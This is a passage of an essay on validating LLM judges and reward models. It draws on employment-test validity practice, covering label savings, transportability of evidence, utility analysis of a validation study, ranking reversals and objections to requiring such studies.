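| 90% | 92% | 33% |
| 95% | 93.5% | 23% |

A developer who watched only the judge's accuracy would think it was improving.

The theorem applies when the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, the labels come from a random sample, and the method is right on average and doesn't use the content of the questions to predict where the judge will fail. Dorner and colleagues extend it to judges that give probabilities, but only for prediction-powered inference. The theorem doesn't cover how well a judge picks the best of four answers.

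How much this limit matters in practice depends on whether grading an answer is as hard as writing one. A judge with a doctor's rubric or an answer key may be much more accurate than the model it grades. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit on the share of labels it can save rises from half to three-quarters. But when a developer has just trained the strongest model available and no answer key exists, it has no better model to use as the judge. Expert labels are also hardest to get in this case.

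Dorner and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions and on MT-Bench. With yes-or-no verdicts, judges reduced the number of labels needed by more than half only when they graded Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. These models are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on them.

### Can a company reuse someone else's evidence?

Instead of running its own validity study, an employer can sometimes rely on a study of the same test at another employer, which is called transportability. Under the Uniform Guidelines, that study must show that the test is valid, and job analyses must show that workers in both places do substantially the same main tasks. The employer should also look at the evidence on fairness.

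The other alternative is validity generalization, which pools many studies. In the 1970s, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that hiring tests seemed to work at some companies and fail at others largely because the studies were small. If the true correlation were 0.25 everywhere, studies of 68 people would still find different correlations by chance, mostly between 0.03 and 0.47, with a standard deviation of about 0.115. If real studies also averaged 0.25 but had a standard deviation of 0.15, removing the variation due to chance would leave a standard deviation of √(0.15² − 0.115²), or about 0.10, for the true correlations. The true correlation would then be above 0.12 in about 90% of workplaces, and an employer filling a similar job might reasonably rely on the pooled result.

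Evidence about judges transfers less well, though this depends on the kind of evidence. Hisada and colleagues moved 79 health conversations and their rubrics from an international benchmark to Japan. A plain translation kept foreign emergency numbers and blood-pressure guidelines, so the researchers had doctors adapt the criteria to Japanese practice. The translated and adapted versions put roughly nine in ten pairs of the 18 models tested in the same order. But on the criteria that had changed, 17.7% of verdicts flipped, compared with 7.3% when the judge graded the same material again. The translation was therefore adequate for comparing models but not for checking individual answers.

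Changing the task can matter even more. In the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, GPT-5.6 Luna matched the human label on 14% of ratings of learners' essays, while individual human raters matched their colleagues on 51%. On answers to everyday questions, the rates were 72% for Luna and 55% for the human raters, though a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched the human label on 68%. Agreement can also differ between criteria within one task. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria, and recommends validating each criterion separately.

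Bias corrections don't work reliably across datasets either. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that adjusting for length helped on a dataset where length was irrelevant to quality but made choices worse on two others, where the reference rankings favored longer answers. For reward models, Shang and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted training results much less well than its accuracy on prompts like those used in training.

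New versions cause the same difficulty, as when essay scores fell 133 points between two releases of Claude Sonnet. Pooling studies of older judges won't solve this, since a new judge isn't a random draw from the old ones. A company can probably reuse evidence that a judge ranks models sensibly on a similar task. It should be much more reluctant to reuse a pass mark, an error rate or evidence about training. A local check is cheap by comparison, since labeling 100 answers costs $1,200. If the judge gets 90 of them right, its true accuracy is probably between 82% and 95%.

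### Is the study worth its price?

Industrial psychologists use utility analysis to compare the value of better hiring with the cost of a test. The usual formula multiplies the number of people hired by the test's correlation with performance, the value of a standard deviation in performance, and how far above average the chosen applicants scored. It then subtracts the cost of testing.

The health company can do the same for its best-of-four choices. Suppose it shows users 2 million answers a year and its current judge has a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 with quality. It hopes to find a judge with a correlation of 0.42. If quality has a standard deviation of one point and the company values a point at ten cents per answer, the better judge is worth

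2,000,000 × (0.42 − 0.27) × 1 × 1.03 × $0.10 = $30,900 a year.

A study of 200 questions with four answers each would tell the two judges apart about 84% of the time if their errors are unrelated. The labels would cost $9,600. The study has value only if it changes which judge the company uses. If there is a 50% chance of that, the expected gain in the first year is $15,450, or about $5,900 after subtracting the cost of the labels.

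This result depends heavily on the assumptions. A company with 200,000 answers a year would expect to gain only $1,545 before costs and to lose about $8,000 after them. The larger company would also lose money if the better judge cost half a cent more per verdict, which would add $40,000 a year across 8 million verdicts.

The average point of quality also leaves out the worst mistakes. About 40,000 of the 2 million answers concern emergencies. If better judging reduced the share of these that are dangerous from 3% to 2.5%, 200 fewer people a year would get a dangerous answer. The study would pay for itself if avoiding each one were worth $48.

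### What happens without the evidence

Skipping a study also does harm, but the harm is harder to see because it doesn't appear as an expense. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and a developer uses a weaker model's answers as the key. The weaker model gets 80 right. Model A gets the same 80 right and five more, while model B gets those 80 and ten more. Under this key, A's extra five correct answers and B's extra ten are counted as wrong, so A scores 95 and B scores 90, although B is better. In a more realistic test, Llama 3 70B, which was right on 79% of exam questions, served as the judge and put the ten leading models badly out of order.

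A developer who acts on a ranking like this may release the wrong model. The waste is easier to price in training. One failed run at $18,900 costs as much as having doctors label nearly 1,600 answers, and the runs behind a frontier model cost far more. The harm to people who follow bad health advice doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. That is the main argument for a requirement, since a company may skip a study that would be well worth its price to everyone affected.

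### Objections to a requirement

Developers may object first to the delay. The study of 200 questions needs about 107 hours of doctors' time, so ten doctors could finish it within two weeks. A two-week delay matters when a company releases a new model every few months, but the company can recruit the doctors and choose the questions while the model is still training. A predictive study of many reward models would take much longer, so it isn't reasonable to delay every release for one.

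A requirement would also favor large firms, as the utility calculation shows, because a study costs the same however many answers a company serves. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) reports paying experts $48,700 to annotate and clean data for one benchmark, which few small companies could afford alone. Companies that use the same open-weight judge and prompt for the same kind of question can share one study, with a small local check for each. Small companies would still be at some disadvantage, particularly those working in unusual fields or languages.

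Publishing the evidence could expose the test's labeled answers, and developers could then train judges and reward models on them. Scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench matched less closely for other developers' reward models than for Malik and colleagues' own, which may be a sign of such training. A company can publish its methods, error rates and a few examples while keeping most of the labeled answers private, but outsiders then have to trust the company or rely on an auditor who can see the rest.

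Box-ticking is harder to prevent. A company could test its judge on easy questions, report 98% agreement and learn nothing about how the judge handles emergencies. Hisada and colleagues made such selective reporting harder by fixing their rules for choosing a judge before comparing the candidates. The rules included the accuracy measure and how much worse a cheaper judge could be and still be chosen. Rules like these help only if someone checks that the company chose a measure relevant to its decision.

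Some of the evidence will also be out of date when the next model arrives. *EuroExec* (2026), a study in which experts evaluated models on business decisions, warns that an organisation can't feasibly add newer models later without repeating the whole study, because it loses access to the original experts. But much of the work can be reused. The health company can keep its job analysis, questions and anchor answers, and pay doctors only to rate a new sample. In Hisada and colleagues' study, doctors reviewed the rubrics once, and the researchers then used those rubrics to grade 18 models.

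The most serious objection is that developers should test the end results instead of the judge. This has some support, because a reward model's test accuracy is only weakly related to the results of training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) and *Nemotron-Cascade* both report further examples of this weak relationship. If a company can directly measure what it cares about, such as whether patients got the right care, that evidence should count for more than any test of the judge.

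But patients' outcomes arrive slowly, and the company has to choose among answers and release models before it has them. In the meantime, it will usually measure end results with another judge. A company that skips validation because it tests end results may therefore still be relying on a judge it hasn't checked.
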